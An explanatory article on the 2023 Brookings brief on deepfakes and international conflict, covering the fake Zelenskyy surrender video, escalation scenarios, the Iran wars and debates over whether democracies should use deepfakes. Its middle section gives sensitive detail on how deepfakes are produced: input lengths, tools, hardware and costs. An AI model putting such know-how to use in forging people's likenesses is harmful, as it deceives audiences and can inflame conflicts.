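# The Brookings report "Deepfakes and International Conflict" and crises set off by deepfakes

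## What is the Brookings report, and what does it claim?

A deepfake is a video, audio recording, image or text that someone has made or altered with artificial intelligence so that it passes for a real record of a person or event. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* is a policy brief about how states and armed groups use deepfakes against each other. Daniel Byman, Chongyang Gao, Chris Meserole and V.S. Subrahmanian wrote it, and the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, published it in January 2023. It is eleven pages long, plus an appendix that explains neural networks to non-technical readers.

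Two of the authors work on security policy and two on computer science. Byman is a professor at Georgetown University and a senior fellow at Brookings, where Meserole directed research on artificial intelligence. Subrahmanian heads the Security and AI Lab at Northwestern University, and Gao was a doctoral student there. Later accounts tend to omit Gao. The Northwestern Buffett Institute's *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes* (2023) names only the other three as authors, although it credits Gao, Subrahmanian and the undergraduate Alex Feng with the deepfake software the report describes. The omission may come from confusion with *The Deepfake Dangers Ahead* (2023), an essay Byman, Meserole and Subrahmanian published without Gao in the Wall Street Journal a month after the report.

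Before the report, most discussion of deepfakes concerned mass propaganda and its effect on democracy. Byman and colleagues argue that military and intelligence services will use the technology much more widely, including in targeted operations, such as faking an order to the defenders of one town or a statement that sets one terrorist leader against another. They expect the benefits to tempt democratic governments too, so they warn democracies against most such uses and propose that several agencies review any exceptions through a "Deepfakes Equities Process".

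### The fake surrender of President Zelenskyy

The brief opens with an incident from the first weeks of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, when hackers broke into the television channel Ukraine 24 and ran messages in President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's name along the bottom of the screen. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) reported in its *Russian War Report* (2022) that the messages urged Ukrainians to give up their weapons and claimed that Zelenskyy had fled Kyiv. In a video of about a minute, a figure with Zelenskyy's face made the same appeal from a presidential podium, telling soldiers to go home to their families because "this war is not worth dying for" (as translated by FBC News).

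The video appeared on a news website that the hackers had also broken into, and a pro-Kremlin Telegram channel shared it. Accounts on VKontakte, the Russian counterpart to Facebook, then spread it further. One copy on Twitter drew more than 120,000 views, Holroyd and Olorunselu (2022) reported in *Deepfake Zelenskyy surrender video is the 'first intentionally used' in Ukraine war*. They also found a fake of Vladimir Putin announcing Russia's surrender, which appeared the same day, apparently in retaliation.

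Few Ukrainians seem to have believed the video. Zelenskyy's head did not fit the body, the body barely moved, and the accent was off. Zelenskyy responded within the day with his own video, calling the fake a "childish provocation", and Facebook, YouTube and Twitter took it down. According to DFRLab, some commenters in Russia said that Zelenskyy had posted the appeal in desperation and then changed his mind. When Michigan Public published *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022), it was still unclear who had made the fake. Byman and colleagues call it "Russia's video" but offer no evidence for the attribution.

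The brief also wrongly dates the video to 2 March 2022. The two news items its notes cite on the incident are from 17 March. DFRLab put the hack on 16 March, and the metadata of the file on Telegram showed that it was created that day, two hours before the upload. The video cannot be from 2 March because fact-checkers at VERIFY traced some of the source images to a press conference on 3 March, according to ACS's *Zelenskyy deepfake reflects new front in Ukraine conflict*.

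*Deepfakes and International Conflict* probably mistakes the date of Ukraine's warning for the date of the fake. On 2 March, Ukraine's Land Forces posted a notice on Facebook about a fake surrender video, and the next day IMI's *Russia will use deep-fake about Ukraine's capitulation* (2022) carried the same text from the government's Center for Countering Disinformation. It began, "Imagine seeing Volodymyr Zelensky on TV making a statement about surrender." Ukrainians had two weeks to absorb the warning before the video arrived, which makes the case a better example of "pre-bunking" (telling an audience about a lie before it comes) than the report's chronology suggests. The report also places Ukraine's warning before the war, but the dated warnings in the press all come from March, after the invasion had begun.

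Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness thought that Ukraine's preparation and the deepfake's poor quality both contributed to its failure. One case can't show how much each mattered. It does show that a forger also needs a way to deliver the fake, and here the delivery was more skilful than the fake itself. Hetzner and Kahn (2022), in *Volodymyr Zelenskyy slams ‘childish’ viral deepfake*, pointed out that skill at breaking into a network doesn't carry over to making a convincing face, or vice versa.

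### How people made deepfakes then, and what it takes now

Hetzner and Kahn estimated that perhaps a few dozen people could make a truly convincing deepfake in March 2022, because the software still required a lot of manual editing. Ten months later, Byman and colleagues wrote that anyone with "a reasonable background in machine learning" could produce them at scale. Their evidence was TREAD (Terrorism Reduction with Artificial Intelligence Deepfakes), a system that Subrahmanian and Gao had helped build at Northwestern.

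TREAD relies on generative adversarial networks (GANs), a 2014 design that pairs two neural networks. The generator produces an image, which at first is little more than random noise. The discriminator receives this image along with real ones and classifies each as real or fake. The generator uses this feedback to make its next image slightly more realistic. As the fakes improve over many rounds, the discriminator makes more mistakes. Training ends when neither network improves further.

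To make a fake video of a target, a TREAD user first needs a "trainer", the person whose speech and expressions will drive the fake. The trainer supplies 15 to 20 minutes of video, the user adds a good headshot of the target and a recording of the target's voice, and the system trains for several hours. This setup is needed only once for each pair of trainer and target. Afterwards the trainer can record anything, in any language and at any length, and TREAD turns it into a video of the target saying the same thing. In the demonstration, Abu Mohammad al-Adnani, a dead Islamic State commander, speaks words from a real video of Bashar al-Assad, then president of Syria. The developers assembled TREAD from free, open-source code, and "Deepfakes and International Conflict" estimates that the necessary hardware costs no more than about $10,000.

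"Deepfakes and International Conflict" concludes that the intelligence service of almost any country could afford that. It is harder to say whether the result would have deceived anyone. The brief describes the output as highly realistic but reports no test with viewers, so it does not really answer Hetzner and Kahn's doubt about quality.

That doubt is much weaker now. Diffusion models have replaced GANs. They learn to remove noise from images, video or sound step by step, so they can start with pure noise and end with a new clip. The Brookings report predicted in a note that developers would soon extend the new image generators to video. In early 2026, the computer scientist Siwei Lyu wrote that the flicker and warping around the eyes and jaw, once reliable signs of a fake, had gone. Lyu (2026), in *Deepfakes leveled up in 2025*, explains that newer video models represent a person's identity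 separately from their motion, so one performance can drive many different faces.

Forgers save the most effort by skipping training, because the model has already learned the general task and the user only has to supply the target's identity. *UniSwap* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a research system from the Chinese University of Hong Kong and Alibaba, illustrates the difference from TREAD well because the two take nearly the same inputs. UniSwap takes a video of one person talking, a single picture of another person and a short clip of that second person's voice. It replaces the face and voice together and keeps the original words and movements. It produces 13.6 frames a second on one data-centre processor, a little over half the speed of ordinary video, and can continue for an hour.

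Voices have become even easier to fake. One of the open models in *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of fakes for testing detectors, typically needs 10 to 30 seconds of speech to clone a person's voice. *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice model, released in November, that anyone can download and run in real time on a laptop or smartphone.

People who do not want to run a model themselves can use a commercial service. TechTarget's *Will 2026 be the year deepfakes go mainstream?* reports that making a deepfake took only a photo and 30 seconds of audio, uploaded to the website of the company ElevenLabs, which produced a video of the person saying whatever the user typed. In September 2026 a reporter for the Chinese business daily Yicai paid 25 yuan, about $3.50, for a video with a swapped face and voice and posted it on several large platforms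 without difficulty (Sina Finance, *25元就能做1条AI换脸视频*, 2026). The software company Surfshark estimates that a minute of fake video used to cost between $300 and $20,000 and can now cost a few dollars. Surfshark sells privacy products and has an interest in alarming figures, but its estimate of the current price is close to what the Yicai reporter paid.

Byman returned to the supply of deepfake tools in March 2026, in an essay for *Foreign Policy* about the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. *Deepfakes are Already Shaping Opinions Around Conflicts* (2026) reports that a single software-sharing site, Hugging Face, has more than 93,000 models that turn text into images, 1,000 that turn it into video and 4,000 that turn it into speech. These counts don't measure how many of the models are any good, or how many people use them to deceive. Still, the brief's premise that nearly any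 party to a conflict can make a realistic fake was a forecast in January 2023, and by late 2026 it describes the present.

### Eight uses, and a ninth effect

The centre of the brief is a list of hostile uses. Byman and colleagues name eight and illustrate them as follows:

- Legitimizing war and uprisings: a video of an American general burning a Koran feeds an insurgency.
- Falsifying orders: a head of state tells the troops to lay down their arms, as in the Zelenskyy video.
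- Sowing confusion: a picture of enemy soldiers raising their flag over a city persuades its defenders to flee.
- Dividing the ranks: a commander laughs at the dead and wounded.
- Undermining popular support: soldiers loot the community they claim to defend.
- Polarizing societies: white police officers shout racial slurs while shooting unarmed Black men.
- Dividing allies: a leader speaks with contempt about an ally's casualties.
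- Discrediting leaders: a former minister in Myanmar appears to confess to bribing Aung San Suu Kyi, in a video that may have been a deepfake.

The entries overlap a good deal. A fake of a general mocking the dead could divide the ranks, weaken support at home and discredit the general all at once, and these headings differ mainly in audience. Only the false orders and the battlefield confusion are plainly the targeted military operations described in the report's thesis. Most of the other uses resemble older propaganda with more convincing images, and "Deepfakes and International Conflict" itself cites earlier examples. In 1939 SS officers in Polish uniforms seized a radio station and broadcast a message against Germany, to give Hitler a pretext for invading Poland. During the Cold War the KGB leaked forged American documents that called for the use of nuclear weapons on the territory of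 NATO members.

Once people know that recordings can be faked, someone caught on a genuine one can gain an advantage by calling it fake. Byman and colleagues credit this idea, the "liar's dividend", to the law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron, who set it out in *Foreign Affairs* in 2019. Malaysia's economic affairs minister and his allies used this defence the same year, when a video appeared to show him having sex with an aide. They called the video a deepfake, although the aide vouched for it, according to the Northwestern Buffett Institute. Such a denial is useful whether or not it is true, because others then have to prove that the recording is authentic.

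The same doubt can also harm honest people. Soldiers who have learned to distrust videos of their commanders may hesitate over a real order, which "Deepfakes and International Conflict" treats as the reverse of soldiers obeying a fake one. Ukraine's warning in March 2022 also carried some of this risk. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at Berkeley, told Michigan Public that some viewers might wonder whether Zelenskyy's next television address was real.

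### What the authors do not claim

Byman and colleagues write that deepfakes "will often fail", and that even one that people believe will rarely be decisive. They expect some to be clumsy and audiences to grow more sceptical. They also cite the historian Thomas Rid, whose study of a century of disinformation found mixed results. Even a failed fake can harm its victim. In one of Rid's cases, American intelligence sent forged letters to several customers of East Germany's trade ministry, saying that the country could take no more orders. The East Germans spotted the forgery, but they did not know who had received it and had to write to every customer.

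Commentators disagreed in the same way over the Zelenskyy video. In the University of Virginia's *Q&A*, Citron saw it as fulfilling the warnings she and Chesney had given about national security. The media scholar David Nemer, in the same interview, thought it brought nothing new. The brief agrees with Citron that the moment was important, calling it a turning point, and with Nemer that this particular fake accomplished little.

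"Deepfakes and International Conflict" cannot show how often better deepfakes would succeed. Byman and colleagues list eight possible uses, with historical parallels, but they assign no probabilities to them and do not rank them by likely harm. They ran no experiment on whether soldiers or officials would act on a fake, and they do not trace any crisis from the release of a video to a government's decision. Their firmest prediction is that security and intelligence officials "will inevitably use" deepfakes. That can be true even if most attempts fail, since an attempt now costs so little.

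## How could a deepfake start or worsen a crisis, and has one done so?

Several of the uses of deepfakes on the Brookings list could start a crisis between states. A fake can give a government a pretext for attacking, pass for a real order, or make people doubt a genuine order or statement.

### Pretexts, orders and doubt

Byman and colleagues suggest that a state could justify striking first by faking a recording that reveals an enemy's plan to invade. They cite two precedents that used cruder methods. In 1939, the SS staged an attack on a radio station. In 2017, hackers spread fake quotations from the emir of Qatar, and several Gulf states then began a confrontation with his country.

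Neither case required AI, and it isn't clear that either involved a deceived government. Hitler knew the truth about the radio attack and needed it only to persuade others. On Qatar, the brief gives the order of events but no evidence that the emir's neighbours believed the quotations, or that they would have left Qatar alone without them. Better checking only protects governments that would otherwise be fooled, so it wouldn't stop one that was looking for an excuse.

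A forged order is aimed at people further down the chain of command. Besides a surrender like the one in the Zelenskyy video, Byman and colleagues imagine a fake commander telling soldiers to retreat, or to launch chemical weapons they do not have. The soldiers could not carry out that last order, but the enemy might well believe it was real. Dumbacher (2025), in *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, recalls a similar fake from 2023, which led people to think Vladimir Putin had interrupted state television to declare a full mobilisation. Soldiers do not normally take orders from television, so a public video can do only limited harm to an army with working communications.

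Doubt about whether a video is real can do damage even if no deepfake fools anyone. Gabon's president once gave a stilted, expressionless video address that may have been a deepfake. His critics questioned whether he was fit to rule, and the military attempted a coup. Byman and colleagues concede that he may just have been ill, and that uncertainty alone may have led each side to its own conclusions. That crisis was domestic. Between states, the same doubt would do the most harm to reassurances, because a government that expects fakes has less reason to trust a rival's televised promise that it is not about to attack.

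### A fake order to strike, step by step

Suppose two neighbouring states, A and B, have massed troops along their border. A deepfake recording appears in which A's president orders a missile strike on one of B's air bases before dawn. Four things have to happen for the recording to lead to fighting.

To start or worsen a crisis, a deepfake must reach decision-makers in the country it is meant to deceive. The forger can post it online and hope that it spreads, or plant it where an intelligence service is likely to look. Social media posts can reach a leader fairly directly. According to Dumbacher, American officials trying to verify an attack might check social media and foreign news alongside satellite data, and President Trump views deepfakes on his own phone and sometimes reposts them.

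B's leaders must then believe the recording, or face a public that does. They can check it against other evidence, since a real order to strike should leave traces, such as moving launchers. But in a border standoff, launchers may be moving anyway, and the recording seems to explain why. Dumbacher also worries that policymakers will trust what they see on their own devices over an intelligence assessment.

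The leaders must also act before they have finished checking. Byman's *Foreign Policy* essay warns that leaders will sometimes have to decide before anyone can properly evaluate the images. In this example, the words "before dawn" set the deadline, and a careful forger would include one. B could telephone A, but A would deny planning a surprise attack whether or not it was planning one, so the denial would be weak evidence. Zelenskyy had an easier task because he could refute a fake surrender by continuing to fight.

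Finally, A has to respond. Suppose B puts its air force on alert and moves its missiles out of their depots. A's government knows it ordered nothing, so it sees a neighbour preparing for war without provocation. It prepares too, which convinces B that the recording was genuine. Both sides are now reacting to real movements, and exposing the fake may no longer be enough to stop them.

The chance that the recording leads to a clash is the product of the chances of the four steps, each given that the earlier ones have happened. If each chance were one in two, a clash would follow one time in 16, and if each were one in ten, one time in 10,000. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a persuasive fake can still fail to cause a clash.

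Cheaper fakes matter because they allow more attempts, which makes at least one success more likely. A hundred independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, would have a 63% chance of producing at least one. Real attempts are not independent, because officials embarrassed by one fake will examine the next more carefully. But in a crisis, a fake becomes more likely to succeed at several steps at once, because leaders already expect an attack and have less time to check.

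### The nuclear version

Erin Dumbacher, a nuclear security fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2025 that a deepfake could start or worsen a nuclear crisis. American and Russian forces stand ready to "launch on warning", which means firing as soon as they detect enemy missiles, before any land. A leader would have only minutes to judge whether the attack was real. An American president can order a launch without anyone's agreement. An intercontinental missile can reach its target within half an hour and cannot be recalled.

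Dumbacher fears that a deepfake would distort how leaders read a real event. After watching a fake video, an American leader might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an offensive, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an attack on an ally. She separately warns that AI software that interprets early warning data could report an attack that is not happening. A Soviet warning system did so without AI in 1983, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged the alarm to be false.

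Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That agreement protects against a machine launching them by itself, but much less against false information reaching the human in charge. Dumbacher cites research finding that people with an average familiarity with AI tend to defer to its output rather than check it.

A deepfake on its own, though, would contradict a warning system that showed no missiles, so it would have to coincide with a test, an exercise or a false alarm, as in Dumbacher's examples. She also points out that the president may wait until a weapon has struck. Because the United States could still retaliate after that, she argues that accuracy should take precedence over speed, and suggests a set period for intelligence officers to validate the information behind a decision to launch.

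In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Herb Lin sets out three hypothetical scenarios in which AI shapes perceptions, contaminates intelligence and disrupts the signals that nuclear states send each other. In another Bulletin article that year, Polina Sinovets discusses Russia's disinformation in October 2022 about a "dirty bomb", a device that scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. She argues that Putin used deepfakes in the campaign and that it risked a war between Russia and NATO. Her example is closer to a real case than Lin's scenarios, but the campaign also used other disinformation, so it is hard to say how much of the risk came from the deepfakes.

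### A fake ultimatum on Russian television

In January 2025, a Russian politician took up a fake threat from Donald Trump to Vladimir Putin. On 22 January, Trump publicly urged Putin to settle the war in Ukraine and threatened tariffs, taxes and sanctions. The next day, a Ukrainian Telegram channel called BAZA posted a video in which Trump appeared to recall the "terrible death" of Libya's Muammar Gaddafi and tell Putin not to let it come to that. The makers had added a Russian dub and the logo and banners of Rossia-1, Russia's most-watched state channel.

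On 27 January Andrey Isayev, a member of the lower house of parliament, complained about the threat on a prime-time programme on the real Rossia-1. He said Trump should think of President Kennedy's fate instead, and mentioned the attempts on Trump's own life. VOA's fact-check *Trump's 'make peace or die' message to Putin is deepfake* traced the quotation to BAZA. BAZA's team had acknowledged the fake in a comment under its own post, saying it wanted to "demoralize" the most active Russians. The channel's website advertises "cool deepfakes".

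The video followed the early steps of the worked example. It reached Isayev, a national politician, who repeated it as fact and answered with a menacing remark of his own. It resembled something Trump had really said the day before, which probably made it easier to believe, though Isayev may also have left the quotation unchecked because it was useful to him. But he commanded no forces, and VOA reports no response from the Russian government.

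### The wars with Iran

Fakes reached far larger audiences in the two recent wars with Iran. During the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran in June 2025, the three most-viewed fake videos drew more than 100 million views in total, according to The Cipher Brief's *When Deepfakes Become Doctrine*. The European Digital Media Observatory called that conflict "The First AI War" because generative AI produced more of the misinformation than older methods did.

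The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Deepfakes about the war spread after the strikes, so they did not start it. The *New York Times* identified more than 110 different AI-generated images and videos in two weeks (Thompson 2026, *Cascade of A.I. Fakes About War With Iran Causes Chaos Online*). They showed explosions that never happened, ruins on streets that nobody had attacked, and protests by nonexistent soldiers. On 2 March, Iranian state media and officials circulated fake footage of a burning skyscraper in Bahrain. It received several million impressions before anyone debunked it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iran’s AI disinformation campaign*.

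Cyabra, a company that tracks influence campaigns, reports in *How Iran Used AI to Fight a War Online* that the pro-Iranian campaign drew more than 145 million views in under two weeks, 72% of them on TikTok. It judged 19% of the accounts it analysed to be inauthentic. It inferred that they were centrally coordinated because they synchronised their posts, reused material and used fixed sets of hashtags. The figures are the company's own, and view counts do not measure how many viewers believed the videos.

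In a 2026 analysis, Brookings tried to measure the scale of the problem using Community Notes, which X users write to add context or corrections to posts. After the war began, users wrote more than 5,000 notes that mentioned AI-generated content, the highest level since generative tools became widely available. Over about two months, such notes made up 7% to 8% of all notes, compared with 1.5% around the 2024 American election.

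These numbers measure suspicion, not confirmed fakes. Some of the posts were probably genuine, as the Brookings analysis acknowledges, and its search terms included broad words such as "bot" and "gemini". The rise also began before the war, with surges after the terrorist attack at Bondi Beach and after violence connected to immigration enforcement in Minnesota.

According to Brookings, the new development in 2026 was that a state used AI content as an extension of its war effort. Iran was the much weaker side militarily, and could use cheap fakes to exaggerate its strength and the damage it had done. The technology had also improved, and many people now asked chatbots what was true. X's chatbot, Grok, flagged videos of the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, as deepfakes, which fed rumours about his whereabouts. This resembled the Gabon episode, except that an AI system helped spread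 the doubt.

Much of the Iranian material had little to do with the routes to escalation in the 2023 brief. *How to Lose an Information War in 10 Days*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes deepfakes of American soldiers regretting a war they had not chosen. Iranian accounts also spread an invented story that Trump's family had bought oil futures before the first strikes. Some of the output was not meant to deceive. The Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* describes Lego-style animations and obviously fabricated videos that mocked Trump.

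Byman's essay identifies three audiences for the campaign: Iranians whose morale the regime wanted to raise, foreign publics who might press their governments to oppose the war, and Americans and Israelis who might tire of it. If the campaign worked on Americans, it would have pushed Washington towards ending the war, which is close to the opposite of tricking an enemy into attacking. Byman also describes an earlier case with a commercial motive. A US congressional commission reported that, to promote its own J-35 fighter, China had circulated fake images of downed French-made Rafale jets during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025.

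These counts show that forgers can reach a mass audience within days, so public pressure on leaders is the better-supported half of the worked example's second step. They don't measure how a leader decides under time pressure. A defence ministry may be unmoved by a video with 50 million views, while one that only a single general sees could matter a great deal.

### Real graves and real warnings

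The evidence that doubt harms people in wartime is more direct. On the first day of the 2026 war, an American strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, at least 110 of them schoolchildren. A UN inquiry later found that the strike had killed 123 children and was a war crime, according to the news site Truthout.

Days after the strike, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. Some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately labelled it AI-generated. Alimardani and Rigot (2026) explain in *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* that the photograph was authentic. They also note that Iran's government had long dismissed evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication. Someone also made a fake video showing girls playing at the school just before the attack,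 which Byman mentions in his essay. A fake about a real event makes the genuine evidence easier to dismiss.

In June 2025, doubt about which warnings were real affected people's immediate safety. Israel warned residents of Tehran to evacuate, but some of the warnings were vague or inaccurate, and some came in the middle of the night during an internet blackout. AI-generated emergency alerts and spoofed official messages circulated at the same time. Alimardani and Rigot write that Iranians had to work out whether a warning was manipulated or a sign of an incoming bombardment. The 2023 brief had predicted a very similar situation for soldiers rather than civilians.

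AI was only part of the cause. Many Iranians distrusted both governments before the first fake alert appeared, and some assumed that their own government was inventing the death toll. Alimardani and Rigot describe AI as adding to an existing crisis of propaganda. They do not estimate how many people ignored a genuine warning because they suspected it was fake.

### The Chinese ship

The closest match to the worked example did not involve a deepfake. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN on 18 September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. That spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the American military. It stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, and the military planned to intercept it.

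Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) reproduces more of CNN's account. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and military planes were already in the air. The report came from an analyst at special operations command, and officials looked at it more closely only shortly before the operation. They found that the analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

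Later coverage relied on CNN's report, which was based on four anonymous sources. US Central Command did not immediately respond to a request for comment, and CNN did not specify what the ship was really carrying, according to the AFP story in The Straits Times, *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The remark about nearly starting a war is one person's judgement, and China might have responded to a boarding with only a protest.

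In this incident, false information reached people who could deploy forces, and they believed it and began to act before checking it. Nobody set out to deceive the Americans, so the incident is not evidence that a hostile forger could get the same reaction. The Iranian videos had millions of viewers, and none of the accounts above links any of them to a military operation. The ship report had a far smaller audience, but it came from inside the military, where people trust an official document more than a TikTok clip.

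A forger might be able to exploit the same weakness by planting a fake in public sources. *How An AI Chatbot Seemingly 'Almost Started A War'* (Greenbaum, 2026) reports that the analyst had used the chatbot to combine open-source material with secret signals intelligence, and that the government had no common standard for verifying what such tools produce. A fake could therefore enter an intelligence report, and the officials who read the report might never see the original video or recording.

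## When might a democratic government use a deepfake itself?

A democracy could plant a fake in an adversary's intelligence reporting as easily as the adversary could do the same to it. In 2023 Byman and colleagues imagined two deepfakes that might do good. One shows a Russian general ordering his troops to withdraw from a besieged Ukrainian city, which lets humanitarian relief in. The other shows a terrorist leader criticising his rivals, which splits the movement.

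Even so, "Deepfakes and International Conflict" advised democratic governments to keep deepfakes out of public information campaigns, even when an adversary already uses them. It argued that "fighting fire with fire" harms democracies far more, because their citizens are used to better information and their political systems depend on an informed public. A government at war also needs its own people to believe it, and one botched fake could discredit what it tells them on hundreds of other subjects. Of the eight uses the report described, it said democracies should not exploit three: dividing allies, undermining popular support and polarizing societies.

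Byman and colleagues urge caution about using deepfakes in secret intelligence operations, but they expect officials to do so anyway when the target is valuable enough. They cite the search for Osama bin Laden, in which the United States reportedly used a house-to-house vaccination programme as cover to confirm that he lived in a compound in Abbottabad. This risked damaging Pakistanis' trust in later health campaigns, and Byman and colleagues write that it did. They reason that a government that accepted that risk may also accept the harm a deepfake could do.

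The comparison is good evidence that democracies feel the temptation. "Deepfakes and International Conflict" infers from the officials' decision to go ahead that they had weighed the harm to public health, but the comparison doesn't show that they did, or that the benefit justified the harm. The vaccinators were also gathering information, whereas a deepfake spreads false information that can mislead people who were never its target. In both cases, much of the harm falls on bystanders, and only once the deception is exposed.

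### Five scenarios and six interviews

Byman and Subrahmanian returned to the question with Daniel Linna, who teaches law and technology at Northwestern. For *Government Use of Deepfakes*, a study published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in March 2024, the three discussed five invented scenarios with six senior figures from the United States, Europe and Asia: a retired American general, a former head of a US intelligence agency, a former senior lawyer at the White House and National Security Council, a retired general from Asia, a technology executive and a disinformation specialist at an EU think tank.

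- Election: a repressive, oil-rich state is in turmoil after its leader apparently stole an election. Western intelligence agencies propose fakes of him taking a payoff, laughing at dead protesters and ordering officials to stuff ballot boxes.
- Genocide: a leader is planning to kill a minority that makes up about 15% of his country, and his intelligence chief wants Western help to overthrow him. The fakes show the leader boasting of what he has stolen from the treasury and calling the majority stupid.
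- Invasion: a state about to attack a small neighbour is preparing fakes in which the neighbour fires first. The proposed answer is a fake of its leader bragging about how easily he fools his own people with such videos.
- Stock market: criminal hackers crash a company's shares with a fake of its billionaire boss admitting that its research has failed. His government considers a fake of a well-known critic vouching for the technology.
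- Theft of drug designs: a pharmaceutical company fills its files with convincing designs that do not work, so that a foreign state that steals them will waste time and money.

All six thought governments should use deepfakes only in limited settings and with proper authorisation, and never to influence their own populations. They all rejected the stock market plan, because a government should not spread lies on behalf of a private company. The former White House lawyer added that the critic would "immediately jump up and deny" the statement.

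All but one of the interviewees were enthusiastic about the fake drug designs. Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian then posed a harder version of the case, in which a Chinese organisation steals 100 versions of an American missile design, 99 of them fake, and builds one of the fakes. The missile explodes and kills six of the organisation's employees. All but one of the interviewees accepted that the thieves would be to blame.

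They disagreed more about the scenarios involving foreign leaders. A retired American officer thought it impossible to confine a deepfake to its intended audience. Others thought deepfakes might sometimes be acceptable in a language that few Americans understand, although subtitles and translation software weaken that safeguard. The technology executive would respond to a human rights abuser's deepfake with perhaps a hundred in return, while others worried about the precedent.

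Six people are too few to represent official opinion, and four of them came from the armed forces, intelligence or national security law. Their enthusiasm for the drug designs is also weak evidence that they would support deepfakes of people, because that plan doesn't attribute false statements to anyone and only a thief would need to see the result.

### The genocide scenario and the seven questions

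The CSIS study draws on the interviews to set out seven questions about any proposed deepfake: whether it will work, who will see it, whom it might harm, whether it is legal, whom it portrays, what it is for, and whether anyone could trace it back to the government that made it. The genocide scenario is a good test because it is the most sympathetic of the five.

It is doubtful that the deepfake would work, because the leader could truthfully call it a fake. Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian suggest that it may be wiser to publish true evidence of his plans and of any earlier ethnic cleansing, perhaps over the country's mobile phone network. His would-be successor runs the intelligence service and should be able to supply some. The deepfake would also reach the whole country and soon the whole internet, and the former White House lawyer said "don't go there" about deepfakes that attract "lots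 of eyeballs".

The possible harms include the deaths of people who rise up against the leader. The leader might also carry out the killings sooner, and his successor might be no better, since the intelligence chief may be changing sides only to save himself. The study suggests that the human rights violations may legally justify the deepfake, particularly as neither man seems to have a legitimate claim to rule, but it cites no authority for this. The deepfake would target a living head of government, and the interviewees wanted deepfakes of such people to be approved at the highest level.

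The goal of preventing mass killing is the strongest part of the case. A president who is unwilling to send troops, as in Rwanda in 1994, may have few other ways to achieve it. But the plan would also install a ruler friendlier to the West, and officials could use the humanitarian aim to justify the political one. The video could also be traced, because the intelligence chief would know where it came from and could reveal this if he fell out with his sponsors. The leader could then dismiss real evidence of genocide as another Western forgery.

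The plan therefore does well on its goal but badly on almost every other question. The study does not weight the questions, so officials who cared enough about the goal could still approve the plan. The study also mentions a variant that looks better, in which the government shows the fake only to the regime's leaders and misleads them into leaving an area unguarded while the minority escapes. This fake would have to convince only a few people for a short time, and it would not depend on a change of government.

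### Ruses, perfidy and peacetime law

The law of war permits many kinds of deception. Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, as Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian quote it, allows "ruses" such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation. It forbids "perfidy", which means leading an enemy to believe that the law entitles him to protection, or requires him to give it, while intending to betray that belief. Under the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a compilation of expert views on international law and cyber operations, fake orders that appear to come from the enemy's own side are ruses. Its example of perfidy is an email that invites enemy forces to meet a Red Cross representative but leads them into an ambush.

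Whether a deepfake is a ruse or perfidy therefore depends on the kind of trust it exploits, not on how realistic it is. A deepfake of an enemy general ordering a retreat is a ruse, but a deepfake of one's own general offering to surrender is perfidy if the aim is to draw enemy troops into the open and shoot them. By this test, even the fake Zelenskyy surrender looks more like a ruse, so the distinction does little to protect public trust.

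Armed forces must also take constant care to spare civilians, which is difficult with a video that anyone can watch. According to the CSIS study, dead people are easier subjects for deepfakes because they cannot lose power or money. But John Tramazzo, a US Army lawyer, pointed out in a 2023 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point that customary law also forbids degrading treatment of the dead.

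In peacetime, the principle of sovereignty protects inherently governmental functions, such as elections, from foreign interference, though some governments deny that sovereignty is a binding rule in its own right. The rule of non-intervention forbids a state from coercing another on matters the other state is free to decide, such as its political system and foreign policy, but lawyers don't agree on what counts as coercion.

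Suppose, to take an example from the CSIS study, that a Western agency leaks Vladimir Putin a deepfake of two senior security officials discussing treason, and he dismisses them. The legal scholar Michael Schmitt defines coercion as an attempt to make a state do something it otherwise would not, which seems to fit the leak. Robert Jennings and Arthur Watts ask whether the state has in effect lost control of the matter. Putin has not, so the deepfake could be legal under their definition even if it is illegal under Schmitt's.

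These rules also developed around physical acts. Foreign agents who sneak into a country and destroy ballots clearly break them. A deepfake is meant to influence what voters believe, and states may usually spread propaganda about each other's elections, so the CSIS study finds that the election scenario might be lawful. In the Lawfare article *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?*, Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian (2024) call the law "potentially permissive" for officials who want to go ahead, so legal advice alone is unlikely to stop them.

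### Three exceptions

According to the CSIS study, the interviewees largely accepted deepfakes in three circumstances: an immediate threat, a tit-for-tat response, and education.

One American military leader would consider using a deepfake against an imminent threat if nothing else could defeat it. The Lawfare article describes a possible case, in which a planted video shows a Russian general voicing disloyalty to Putin on the eve of an invasion. Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian's main objection is that the deceived leader might purge his officers or attack sooner. Showing the video to only a few people does little to reduce that risk if those people command an army. The three writers also expect the public to find out eventually, because fact-checkers or later detection tools may expose the video, or an agency proud of its success may leak it.

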